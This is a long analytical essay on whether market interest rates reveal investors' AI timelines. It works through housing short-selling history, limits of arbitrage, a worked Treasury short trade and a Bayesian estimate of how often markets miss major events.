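To sell a share short, a trader borrows it, sells it, and later buys an identical one to give back. This doesn't work with houses, because nobody lends them out for this purpose and no two are identical. Someone who thought house prices were too high could only rent instead of buying, or sell a home they already owned.

*Divergence of Opinion and Risk* (Bart and Masse, 1981) summarises a 1977 argument by the economist Edward Miller that an asset's price reflects only the expectations of the most optimistic minority, who are the people trading. Suppose 100 identical houses are for sale and there are 1,000 possible buyers, whose valuations range evenly from $100,000 to $300,000. The 100 most optimistic buyers get the houses at a price of about $280,000, although the average valuation is $200,000. If opinions diverge until valuations range evenly from zero to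 $400,000, the average stays the same but the price rises to $360,000. The other 900 people could become more pessimistic without affecting the price.

The argument has limits. Buyers who understand it should bid less, because winning means most other people valued the house less. High prices also encourage builders to put up more houses.

The instruments for betting against housing became available late in the boom. Banks had traded credit default swaps on corporate and government bonds since the 1990s, but a standard contract for mortgage bonds arrived only in June 2005, according to Naked Capitalism's *FCIC Report Misses Central Issue* (2011). The ABX index followed in January 2006. That May, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange launched futures on house prices, but too few people traded them for a big fund to place a big bet.

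In *Tranching, CDS, and Asset Prices*, Fostel and Geanakoplos (2012) argue that this timing made both the boom and the crash worse. A simplified version of their model shows why. A bond pays $1 if things go well and $0.20 if they don't. Every investor starts with one bond and $1 in cash, and their estimates of the chance of a good outcome are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The average investor therefore values the bond at $0.60.

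| What investors can do | Price of the bond | Chance of a good outcome that the price implies |
|---|---|---|
| Only buy and sell it for cash | $0.68 | 60% |
| Also borrow $0.20 against each bond | $0.75 | 69% |
| Bet on either outcome with swaps, using cash or bonds as collateral | $0.55 | 44% |

Borrowing raises the price because it lets optimists buy more. In the real market, the average down payment among the half of risky mortgage borrowers who put down the least fell from 14% in 2000 to 2.7% in mid-2006. Swaps lower the price because they let pessimists bet against a bond without owning it, and because optimists who sell them this insurance tie up cash they would otherwise have spent on bonds. Fostel and Geanakoplos conclude that if swaps had arrived at the same time as mortgage bonds, prices would not have risen as high and the crash would have been milder.

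The theory explains the size of the boom better than the timing of the fall, since the price of insuring BBB mortgage bonds barely moved in 2006 despite the new contracts. Fostel and Geanakoplos observe that swaps tend to appear in a market only after people recognise a significant risk of default. Swaps could therefore be partly a result of the same worry that brings prices down.

Pessimists' trades in the new contracts may even have kept the boom going by giving optimists more of what they wanted to buy. Every swap buyer needs a seller, and banks found sellers by building CDOs out of swaps on BBB bonds and offering them to investors who wanted the income. Naked Capitalism reports that betting against mortgages was cheaper through these CDOs than through the ABX index, and suggests a link between the new contract and the surge in very bad lending that followed.

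### What Burry and Paulson went through

Michael Burry, who ran the hedge fund Scion Capital, recalls in RealClearMarkets' *I Saw a Looming Crisis, Why Not the Fed?* (2010) that he began to worry about housing in 2003, when lenders brought back interest-only mortgages. He then had to persuade investment banks to create swaps on subprime mortgages, according to WAMC's *How a Few Made Millions Betting Against the Market* (2010). By mid-2005 he had bought protection on billions of dollars of mortgage bonds and financial companies' bonds.

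Burry also had to make sure that the banks could pay if he was right. He spread the swaps across six of them, avoided Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, and insisted that the banks send him his gains in cash each day.

His own investors were a bigger problem. While the fund was still paying premiums, some doubted his forecast and demanded their money back, according to PrivacyTools' *Michael Burry*. Under constant pressure from investors, he sold most of the swaps during 2007. He sold the rest by early 2008, before many of the worst mortgage losses had come in, because he feared what the government might do. Burry made $100 million for himself and more than $700 million for the investors who had stayed, then closed the fund in 2008.

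John Paulson's firm, Paulson & Co., became concerned about lending standards in 2005 and also bought swaps. He explains the bet's appeal in a BNN Bloomberg interview, *John Paulson on Frothy US Housing Market*. BBB subprime bonds yielded about 6% and Treasuries about 5%, so selling $100 of the bonds short and putting the proceeds into Treasuries cost a net $1 a year. Over three years, an investor would pay $3 for a potential gain of up to $100 if the bonds defaulted.

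At those prices, the bet was worth making for anyone who thought there was more than a 3% chance of a total loss within three years. Lehman's analysts had estimated a 20% chance of losses big enough to wipe out the lowest-rated bonds. So the bet looked good even on the estimates of housing optimists, but investors seem not to have used those estimates.

Paulson opened two funds in mid-2006 just for this bet, and one of them gained 590% in 2007, according to NYU Stern. Such a return was possible because swaps need little money up front. A fund with $100 million could insure $1 billion of bonds for about $10 million a year, and would gain $600 million if the bonds lost 60% of their value.

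### Being right too early

Burry's trouble with his investors closely matches a model by Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*. Limits to arbitrage are the costs and risks that stop informed traders from correcting a wrong price. In the model, a few specialists know what an asset is worth, but the money they trade with belongs to clients who don't. The clients can't assess the strategy, so they judge the manager by recent results. If a fund starts with F₁ and puts D into a bet that loses a fraction L of its value, the fund is left with

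F₂ = F₁ − aDL

where a measures how strongly clients react. If a is 1, the fund shrinks only by what it has lost. If a is above 1, clients also take money out.

Suppose a fund has $100 million, puts $80 million into a bet and loses $20 million of it. If a is 2, clients withdraw another $20 million, leaving the fund with $60 million. The price is now further from the correct value, so the bet is better, but the manager has less money to put into it. Managers who foresee this make smaller bets to begin with. It is reasonable for clients to withdraw, because they can't tell whether the manager was unlucky or wrong.

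Prices can stay wrong even when money isn't short. In the model of Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, informed traders could burst a bubble whenever they liked if enough of them sold together. But they notice the bubble at different times, and none of them knows how many others have noticed. The price meanwhile rises at a rate g, faster than the interest rate r. If h is the yearly chance of a crash and β is the fraction of the price that a crash would remove, a trader gains by staying in as long as

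g − r > hβ

If the price is rising by 15% a year, the interest rate is 5% and a crash would cut the price by 40%, the trader sells only when the chance of a crash exceeds 25% a year. A bubble can therefore keep growing after every informed trader knows about it. A news event can end it by giving them all a reason to sell at once, even if the event reveals little new information. Italy's first lockdown may have had some of that effect in February 2020, though it also revealed a lot.

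Fund managers had trouble during the internet boom of the late 1990s whether they held technology shares or avoided them. Stanley Druckenmiller knew that the shares were overvalued but held on too long: "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." The Tiger Fund refused to buy them, fell behind its rivals and closed.

Riding a bubble makes much less sense with long-term Treasury bonds. An overpriced TIPS bond doesn't gain 15% a year while its owner waits for others to sell, so an investor who expects real yields to jump has little reason to keep it. But impatient clients are at least as much of a problem for a bet on AI as they were for Burry.

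### The bond trade of January 2023

The simplest trade that Chow and colleagues suggested in 2023 was to short LTPZ, the TIPS fund in their example of a three-point rise in rates. The market for US government bonds is far deeper than any market for mortgage swaps was. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasuries at the time, so a $10 billion bet would have equalled 0.06% of the market. That size would let a believer place a big bet easily, but it also means that a few believers could hardly move the price.

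The 30-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to about 3% at the August 2026 auction. For a bond with a duration of 20, that rise of 1.4 percentage points cuts the price by about 28%. A short seller gains less than that, because they must pay the lender the bonds' income, including the adjustment for inflation, but they also earn interest on the cash from the sale. The table assumes that over these 3.65 years the real yield averaged 2.2%, inflation 3%, interest on cash 4.5% and the fee for borrowing the bonds 0.5% a year.

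| Item | Gain or loss per $100 of bonds sold short |
|---|---|
| Fall in the price | +$28.0 |
| Real income owed to the lender | −$8.0 |
| Inflation adjustment owed to the lender | −$11.0 |
| Borrowing fee | −$1.8 |
| Interest on the proceeds | +$16.4 |
| Profit | $23.6 |

Using a more exact figure for the fall in price, 24%, lowers the profit to about $20, or between 5% and 6% a year on the amount sold. That is a decent result, though far smaller than Paulson's.

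Holding the bond trade cost about $1.20 a year per $100, close to what Paulson paid, but the trade risked much more. Paulson could lose a few dollars per $100 if housing held up. The bond trader would have lost roughly $50 per $100 if the 30-year real yield had returned to minus 0.44%, its level as recently as November 2021.

The trade also had bad stretches. A client who joined at the October 2023 high would soon have been down about 10%, because the real yield then fell by half a point. A similar fall came in autumn 2026, when the ordinary 30-year yield peaked at 5.66% on 5 October and dropped 0.4 points in about a month. It then rose 0.22 points in a single week to 5.48% on 13 November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week* (2026). If real yields moved by the same amount, the trader lost about 8% and then regained half of that in a week.

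Chow and colleagues also mentioned funds that do the short selling for their investors, including one called TTT that bets three times its value against long-term Treasuries. They calculated that a rise of three percentage points in rates would earn its investors 162%. But such a fund resets its bet every day, so it loses money if bond prices fluctuate and end up where they began. With annual volatility of 15%, a triple short fund would lose about 13% in a year this way, and a believer who waited five years could lose half the investment.

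The profit on the simple trade is very weak evidence that the AI forecast behind it was right. Inflation, government deficits and corporate borrowing probably caused much of the rise in yields, so someone who worried about the deficit and had never thought about AI could have made the same profit on the same trade. If AI caused a fifth of the rise, it contributed about $5.60 of the $28, and holding the position cost about $4.40. On that assumption, a trader who was right only about AI would barely have broken even.

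Nobody can yet bet on transformative AI as specifically as Burry bet on mortgages. Chow and colleagues propose, as future work, contracts whose payments depend on economic growth, such as GDP-linked bonds or swaps. If these had a liquid market, an investor who expected 30% growth could bet on it without also betting on the federal budget.

### Options, AI shares and private stakes

Investors who hold this belief can trade on it with bonds or other assets. The main options differ in how easy they are to trade, what they cost to hold and what else affects their price.

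| Trade | Access | Cost of waiting | Other forces that move the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling long-term bonds short | Very easy, in almost any amount | About $1.20 a year per $100 in the example above | Inflation, deficits, central banks |
| Options on long-term rates | Easy for institutions, harder for individuals | One payment up front | The same, plus demand for protection |
| Shares in AI suppliers | Very easy | Little, but the whole stake is at risk | Competition, profit margins, interest rates |
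| Stakes in private AI companies | By invitation | Money tied up for years | The same as for shares, plus terms set by the company |

Options come closest to the housing bet, because the most the buyer can lose is the price of the option. Suppose the 30-year yield typically moves by one percentage point a year, with equal odds of rising or falling, and an option pays one point for each point the yield has risen beyond three after five years. If yearly moves follow a bell curve, a fair price for the option is about 0.09 points. If the yield rises six points, the option pays three points, or about 32 times its price.

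So the bet is worth making for someone who sees more than about a 3% chance of such a rise within five years, the same threshold as for Paulson's trade. Options on extreme moves usually cost more than this formula suggests. But in the 2023 model, a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years adds 6.5 points, so a believer who thinks other investors might soon adopt that view should find the odds attractive. A five-year option is useless, however, if they don't adopt it until year six.

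Shares in companies that supply the AI industry have earned far more than the bond trade. Nvidia's share price rose more than twelvefold in the three years after the end of 2022, while the bond trade earned less than a quarter of the amount sold. Share prices are a poor guide to AI timelines, as Chow and colleagues warn, but an investor can profit from AI shares without using them to infer timelines. AI companies can become very profitable without 30% economic growth or any change in real rates.

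This gives believers a good reason not to trade bonds. If they put their money and attention into shares, their belief affects Nvidia's share price but has little effect on bond yields. They would still push yields up a little if they sold long-term bonds to pay for the shares, but not if they owned no bonds or bought the shares out of their salaries.

A stake in a leading AI laboratory would be an even more direct bet. But while a laboratory is private, it can choose its investors, and outsiders can't sell its shares short. Miller's argument then applies as it did to houses, and the price mostly reflects the opinions of the most optimistic buyers. A very high valuation doesn't show how many investors considered the company and thought it was worth much less.

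### Which market do Treasuries resemble?

Treasuries, like US shares in early 2020, are easy to bet against. Traders can sell them short in huge amounts, and investors who only have doubts can switch to shorter bonds. A lack of ways to bet against housing helps to explain why it stayed overpriced, mostly before 2006, but critics of the interest-rate argument can't explain low real yields the same way.

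Having the right instruments doesn't guarantee a fast reaction, since share prices also reacted late to COVID-19 in 2020. The bond trader's wait is more like Burry's than Ackman's. Holding the position for five years would cost only about 6% of its value, but a fall in yields of half a percentage point would cost about 10% and could end the trade early. That fall may come long before anyone can tell whether the forecast was right.

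## How much weight should the precedents take away from interest rates?

Investors can easily bet against Treasury bonds, but that doesn't make interest rates a reliable guide if investors' forecasts are wrong. Anyone using rates to judge when transformative AI will arrive therefore has to estimate how likely investors are to be wrong. Low rates are strong evidence against short timelines if that chance is small, and nearly worthless as evidence if investors are almost certain to be wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after seeing evidence, covers the cases in between.

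### From the chance of a miss to a forecast

Suppose transformative AI is either near (within about ten years) or much further off. Under Bayes' rule, observing low interest rates multiplies the odds that it is near by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of low rates if AI is near divided by the chance of low rates if it is far off.

Assume that low rates are certain if AI is far off. This is a fair simplification, because "low" only means below what the 2023 model gives for short timelines, and wars or deficits would rarely push real rates that high. Assume also that investors who saw AI coming would demand much higher rates. Rates could then be low with AI near only if investors had missed it. Call the chance of such a miss m. Starting from even odds, the probability that AI is near becomes

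m / (1 + m)

The table adds two other starting points. The value 0.26 is the chance that prices still don't reflect what ChatGPT revealed, if the average lag is three years.

| Chance of a miss (m) | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 9% | 29% |
| 0.26 | 6% | 21% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 47% | 78% |

Even if investors would fail to anticipate transformative AI half the time, low interest rates would still cut a 50% forecast of it to 33%. The 50% has to be the forecaster's estimate before considering interest rates. If it already accounts for low rates, applying the formula counts them twice.

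Even perfectly rational investors would miss that AI is near if the best evidence is still inside a few laboratories. COVID-19 and housing are therefore relevant only to the part of m that comes from how investors handle public evidence.

### If investors see AI coming and rates stay low anyway

Investors might expect transformative AI and still accept low returns on bonds, as in some of the models in which AI lowers rates. Let u be the chance of this among investors who are paying attention. Low rates with AI near then have a probability of

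m + (1 − m)u

If m is 0.26 and u is 0.5, this is 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.63, and a 50% forecast falls to 39%. If u were zero, the forecast would fall to 21%.

| m | u = 0 | u = 0.25 | u = 0.5 | u = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 25% | 35% | 44% |
| 0.26 | 21% | 31% | 39% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 38% | 43% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 48% | 49% | 49% |

The more someone doubts the pricing model, the less the precedents change the answer. Raising m from 0.1 to 0.5 moves the answer from 9% to 33% when u is zero, but only from 35% to 43% when u is 0.5.

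No data determine u, but a moderate value is easy to defend for an AI boom. Maresca's 2025 model and the later one described on Marginal Revolution predict opposite effects on rates. Andrews and Farboodi also cite work by Wachter and Wachter, who argue that the AI spending of big technology companies implies high expected growth, with a lot of uncertainty. If that is right, some well-informed people already expect a boom while rates remain low.

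Growth forecasts suggest a lower u. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, a September 2025 podcast episode, Halperin said that banks' and consultancies' ten-year growth forecasts were on average "more or less unchanged". If investors had expected a boom but accepted low rates, those forecasts should have risen. Suppose they would rise nine times out of ten in that case, and never if investors had missed AI or it was far off. Then, if AI is near, the probability of seeing both low rates and flat forecasts is 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 0.30. This lowers the probability that AI is near from 39% to 23%. But the economists who write these forecasts aren't the people trading bonds, the figures are more than a year old, and growth forecasts don't cover extinction.

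### Why two famous failures can't settle m

Critics chose COVID-19 and housing because markets failed in both cases, so the two cases are nearly useless for estimating how often markets fail. If public evidence has pointed to a huge event on 50 occasions, and investors had a 10% chance of missing each one, there is a 97% chance that critics could find at least two failures. If investors had a 50% chance of missing each one, critics could almost certainly find two, so finding them hardly helps to distinguish the two failure rates. Two occasions picked at random would be far more informative, because the chance that both were failures would be 1% at a 10% failure rate and 25% at a 50% rate.

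Some people who profited from the 2020 crash think this objection doesn't apply to them. In comments on *Zoom Technologies, Inc. vs. the Efficient Markets Hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the trader Wei Dai reports losing 80% of the paper profits on a bet against the market and still gaining ten times the original stake. Dai considers this gain strong evidence against market efficiency from a personal point of view, where selection bias isn't an issue.

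Dai is partly right. A fairly priced bet that pays either ten times the stake or nothing wins one time in ten, so a single win can multiply the odds that the price was wrong by at most ten. The win is much weaker evidence for everyone else, because they hear mostly from winners. If 1,000 people place such bets, about 100 will win by luck, and their stories are the ones that spread. Halperin makes the same point in the Future of Life Institute interview, saying that people talk about the money they made on Bitcoin but not about what they lost on other cryptocurrencies.

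A fairer comparison needs to include cases where markets were right, cases where a feared risk turned out to be minor, and at least one case where investors expected too much.

### What share prices knew about Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, followed the shares of its four main contractors through the day. By 11:52, so many people were selling Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in its shares. Morton Thiokol's shares ended the day down 11.86%. Shares in the other three companies fell by 5% to 8.5% within half an hour but finished only 2% to 3% down. A presidential commission took more than four months to conclude that the seals in Morton Thiokol's boosters had failed.

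The size of the fall also looks right. The company lost about $200 million in market value, close to Maloney and Mulherin's rough estimate of the total the disaster later cost it.

*Efficient markets and Challenger* (2016), a blog post by Information Transfer Economics, disputes the story. It simulates four shares that suffer the same shock and then move at random, and finds that the real prices look much like the simulated ones. Luck alone would have made Morton Thiokol, the company at fault, the biggest loser one time in four. Luck is a possible explanation, but not the best one. Morton Thiokol's shares fell by more than six times their usual daily variation, and the fall lasted at least two months while the other three companies' shares matched or beat the market.

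However, Maloney and Mulherin found no fall in Morton Thiokol's share price before the explosion. The company had known about the problem for at least a year. Three months before the launch, it asked a meeting of outside experts for help, and on the morning of the launch its engineers recommended a delay. The day before the launch, a financial newspaper reported that analysts at one brokerage were bullish on the company. Forecasting transformative AI is much more like predicting the explosion than identifying the company responsible afterwards, so in the Challenger case the market failed the part of the test that matters most for AI.

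### Lithium and the hydrogen bomb

The evidence for Alchian's lithium story is weaker than Chow and colleagues suggest. They describe a 461% rise in Lithium Corporation of America's shares as following the 1954 bomb tests, but that figure covers the whole year, according to Newhard's *The stock market speaks* (2014). The price rose from $5.125 to $28.75, but it had already gained 73% by the end of February, before the first US test of a lithium-fuelled hydrogen bomb on 1 March. Shares in the producers of rival metals also rose that year, by 61% to 64%. The use of lithium wasn't a complete secret either, since the magazine *Popular Science* had speculated in 1952 that hydrogen bombs might contain it.

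The lithium producer's shares still stood out, rising 48% in the three weeks after the test. The buyers were right, since the company's sales doubled in 1955 and again in 1956.

Alchian remembered doing the study before the test, using prices from late 1953. Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, checked that period and found unusually high returns from mid-November to mid-December. The result is fragile, because it is no longer statistically significant at the usual level if the comparison period ends in June instead of July. On 30 November the company reported revenue per share eight times higher than a year earlier. Traders may have been anticipating those results without knowing anything about bombs, although the revenue could have come from government orders.

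If traders did uncover the secret, the closest parallel in AI is the rise in Nvidia's share price. A few informed buyers affect the share price of a small company with one main product much more visibly than they affect the yield on a 30-year Treasury bond.

### Alarms that investors ignored

Investors have ignored many warnings without losing much. Baker, Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *The Unprecedented Stock Market Reaction to COVID-19*, read newspaper explanations for every day since 1900 on which US shares moved by more than 2.5%. There were more than 1,100 such days before 24 February 2020, and journalists attributed none of them to disease. That period includes the 1918 flu, which killed about 2% of the world's population, and the flu pandemics of 1957–58 and 1968, each of which killed at least 100,000 Americans. SARS caused a modest, brief rise in volatility in 2003, and H1N1 swine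 flu barely affected it in 2009.

This calm was mostly sensible, since none of these outbreaks did nearly as much economic damage as COVID-19. But it doesn't show that investors can tell a real danger from a false one, because investors who ignored every outbreak would have stayed calm too. Baker and colleagues find that in January 2020, COVID-19 featured in news about market volatility only about as much as SARS and Ebola had, so investors hadn't yet recognised that this outbreak would matter more.

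Because m is the chance of a miss when the event really is coming, false alarms can't lower it. They support the calculation's other assumption, that rates stay low when AI is far off.

The year 2000 computer bug is a slightly different case. Many programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. US shares rose strongly in 1999 anyway, and there were few serious failures when 2000 arrived. But companies and governments had spent heavily on repairs, so investors may have believed the warnings and trusted the repairs. Some bond investors could likewise take the risk of extinction from AI seriously while expecting governments or developers to prevent it.

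### When investors expected too much

In the dot-com boom, investors paid very high prices for internet companies. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, peaked in March 2000 and lost 78% by October 2002. The internet changed the economy, but many of the companies never made the profits their share prices implied.

Bond yields were also high. Ten-year TIPS yielded more than 4% in early 2000, although the US economy grew by only about 2% a year over the following decade. Some of that yield came from TIPS being new and hard to trade, and the Federal Reserve was raising rates. Still, the episode shows that investors can err in either direction.

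If investors sometimes get carried away by new technology, rates could be high even with AI far off, which makes low rates slightly weaker evidence. If that happens 20% of the time, with m at 0.26 and u at zero, the answer rises from 21% to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.8), or 25%. But investors who get carried away by new technology are also less likely to overlook it. If that lowers m to 0.15, the answer drops to 16%.

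The comparison cases resemble a forecast of AI in different respects:

| Case | Like a forecast of AI | Unlike it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Specialists knew of the danger before the public did | Prices moved only after the explosion |
| Lithium | A few insiders understood a powerful new technology | One small company stood to gain, within about two years |
| SARS and H1N1 | Early data couldn't show how bad things would get | Investors could look back at earlier outbreaks |
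| Year 2000 bug | Preparation could prevent the damage | Everyone knew the date |
| Dot-com boom | Investors poured money into a technology that they expected to change the economy | Few expected anything close to 30% growth |

Only events that happened can help estimate m. Counting COVID-19 and housing as misses, and Challenger and lithium as successes, gives two misses out of four. Even if these four events were a random sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81% (a 90% range, assuming every rate was equally likely to begin with). A 50% forecast would then fall to between 16% and 45%. Counting Challenger as a miss instead raises the observed miss rate from one half to three quarters, and the revised forecast from 33% to 43%.

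The study of births by DellaVigna and Pollet is better evidence, because they chose industries by their sensitivity to the age of the population, not by whether investors had mispriced them. They found that investors reacted late to demand more than five years away. Halperin also accepts that markets are worse at pricing distant events. He gives the example of betting on US presidential elections, where people with no real chance can have surprisingly good odds four years ahead because betting against them ties up money for so long. So m should be well above zero for AI that is five to ten years away, but these cases don't justify a value close to one.

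### A market error doesn't bring AI closer

Under the formula, investors' slow reaction to COVID-19 is no reason to conclude that AI is closer than they think. Even if m is one, a 50% forecast stays at 50%, because investors who can't see AI coming would accept low rates whether it was near or far.

Low interest rates could be evidence for short timelines only if they were more likely when transformative AI is near than when it is far off. Maresca's 2026 model makes that possible, but the effect would be small. If rates were always low when AI is near and low 90% of the time when it is far off, seeing low rates would raise a 50% probability that AI is near to only 53%.

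A subtler version of the mistake relies on who was right in 2020. According to Econlib, Yudkowsky was among those who took the virus seriously in February and then bought shares on the day the market hit its low. He also expects AI to cause extinction. His record may be a reason to listen to him, but that is separate evidence about a forecaster, and weighing it would require looking at all his public predictions, including the failures.

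### Counting one doubt twice

Fama's joint hypothesis problem makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. A critic might cite low rates as evidence both that investors are inattentive and that the Ramsey rule is wrong. Either explanation would be enough to account for low rates, so they can't be full evidence for both.

The simplest way to make this error is to add m and u. With m = 0.26 and u = 0.5, the sum is 0.76 and the answer is 43% instead of 39%. If both were 0.6, the sum would be 1.2, which is impossible for a probability, and low rates would appear to raise a 50% forecast to 55%. Multiplying u by (1 − m) before adding it to m avoids this, because it applies the doubt about the model only to investors who noticed AI.

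The formula doesn't stop a forecaster from using one observation to raise both m and u. Suppose a forecaster starts with m at 0.26 and u at 0.25, which gives 31%, and then considers the fall in yields that Andrews and Farboodi found around AI releases. If AI news caused the fall, investors are paying attention but rates don't move as the Ramsey rule predicts. The forecaster should then lower m, perhaps to 0.15, and raise u, perhaps to 0.5, which gives 37%. Raising both to 0.5 would give 43%. If Björkegren is right that the total effect of AI releases is hard to distinguish from zero, the fall is a poor reason to change either number.

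The two doubts also apply to different outcomes. The models in which yields stay low describe a boom, not extinction, but investors are more likely to miss extinction because a correct bet on it may never pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that m is 0.26 and u is 0.5 for a boom, while m is 0.6 and u is 0.1 for extinction. Low rates then have a probability of 0.63 before a boom and 0.64 before extinction. With the 2023 model's 15% chance that transformative AI causes extinction, low rates reduce a 50% forecast of transformative AI to 39%. Applying the larger value of each doubt to both outcomes would give 44%.
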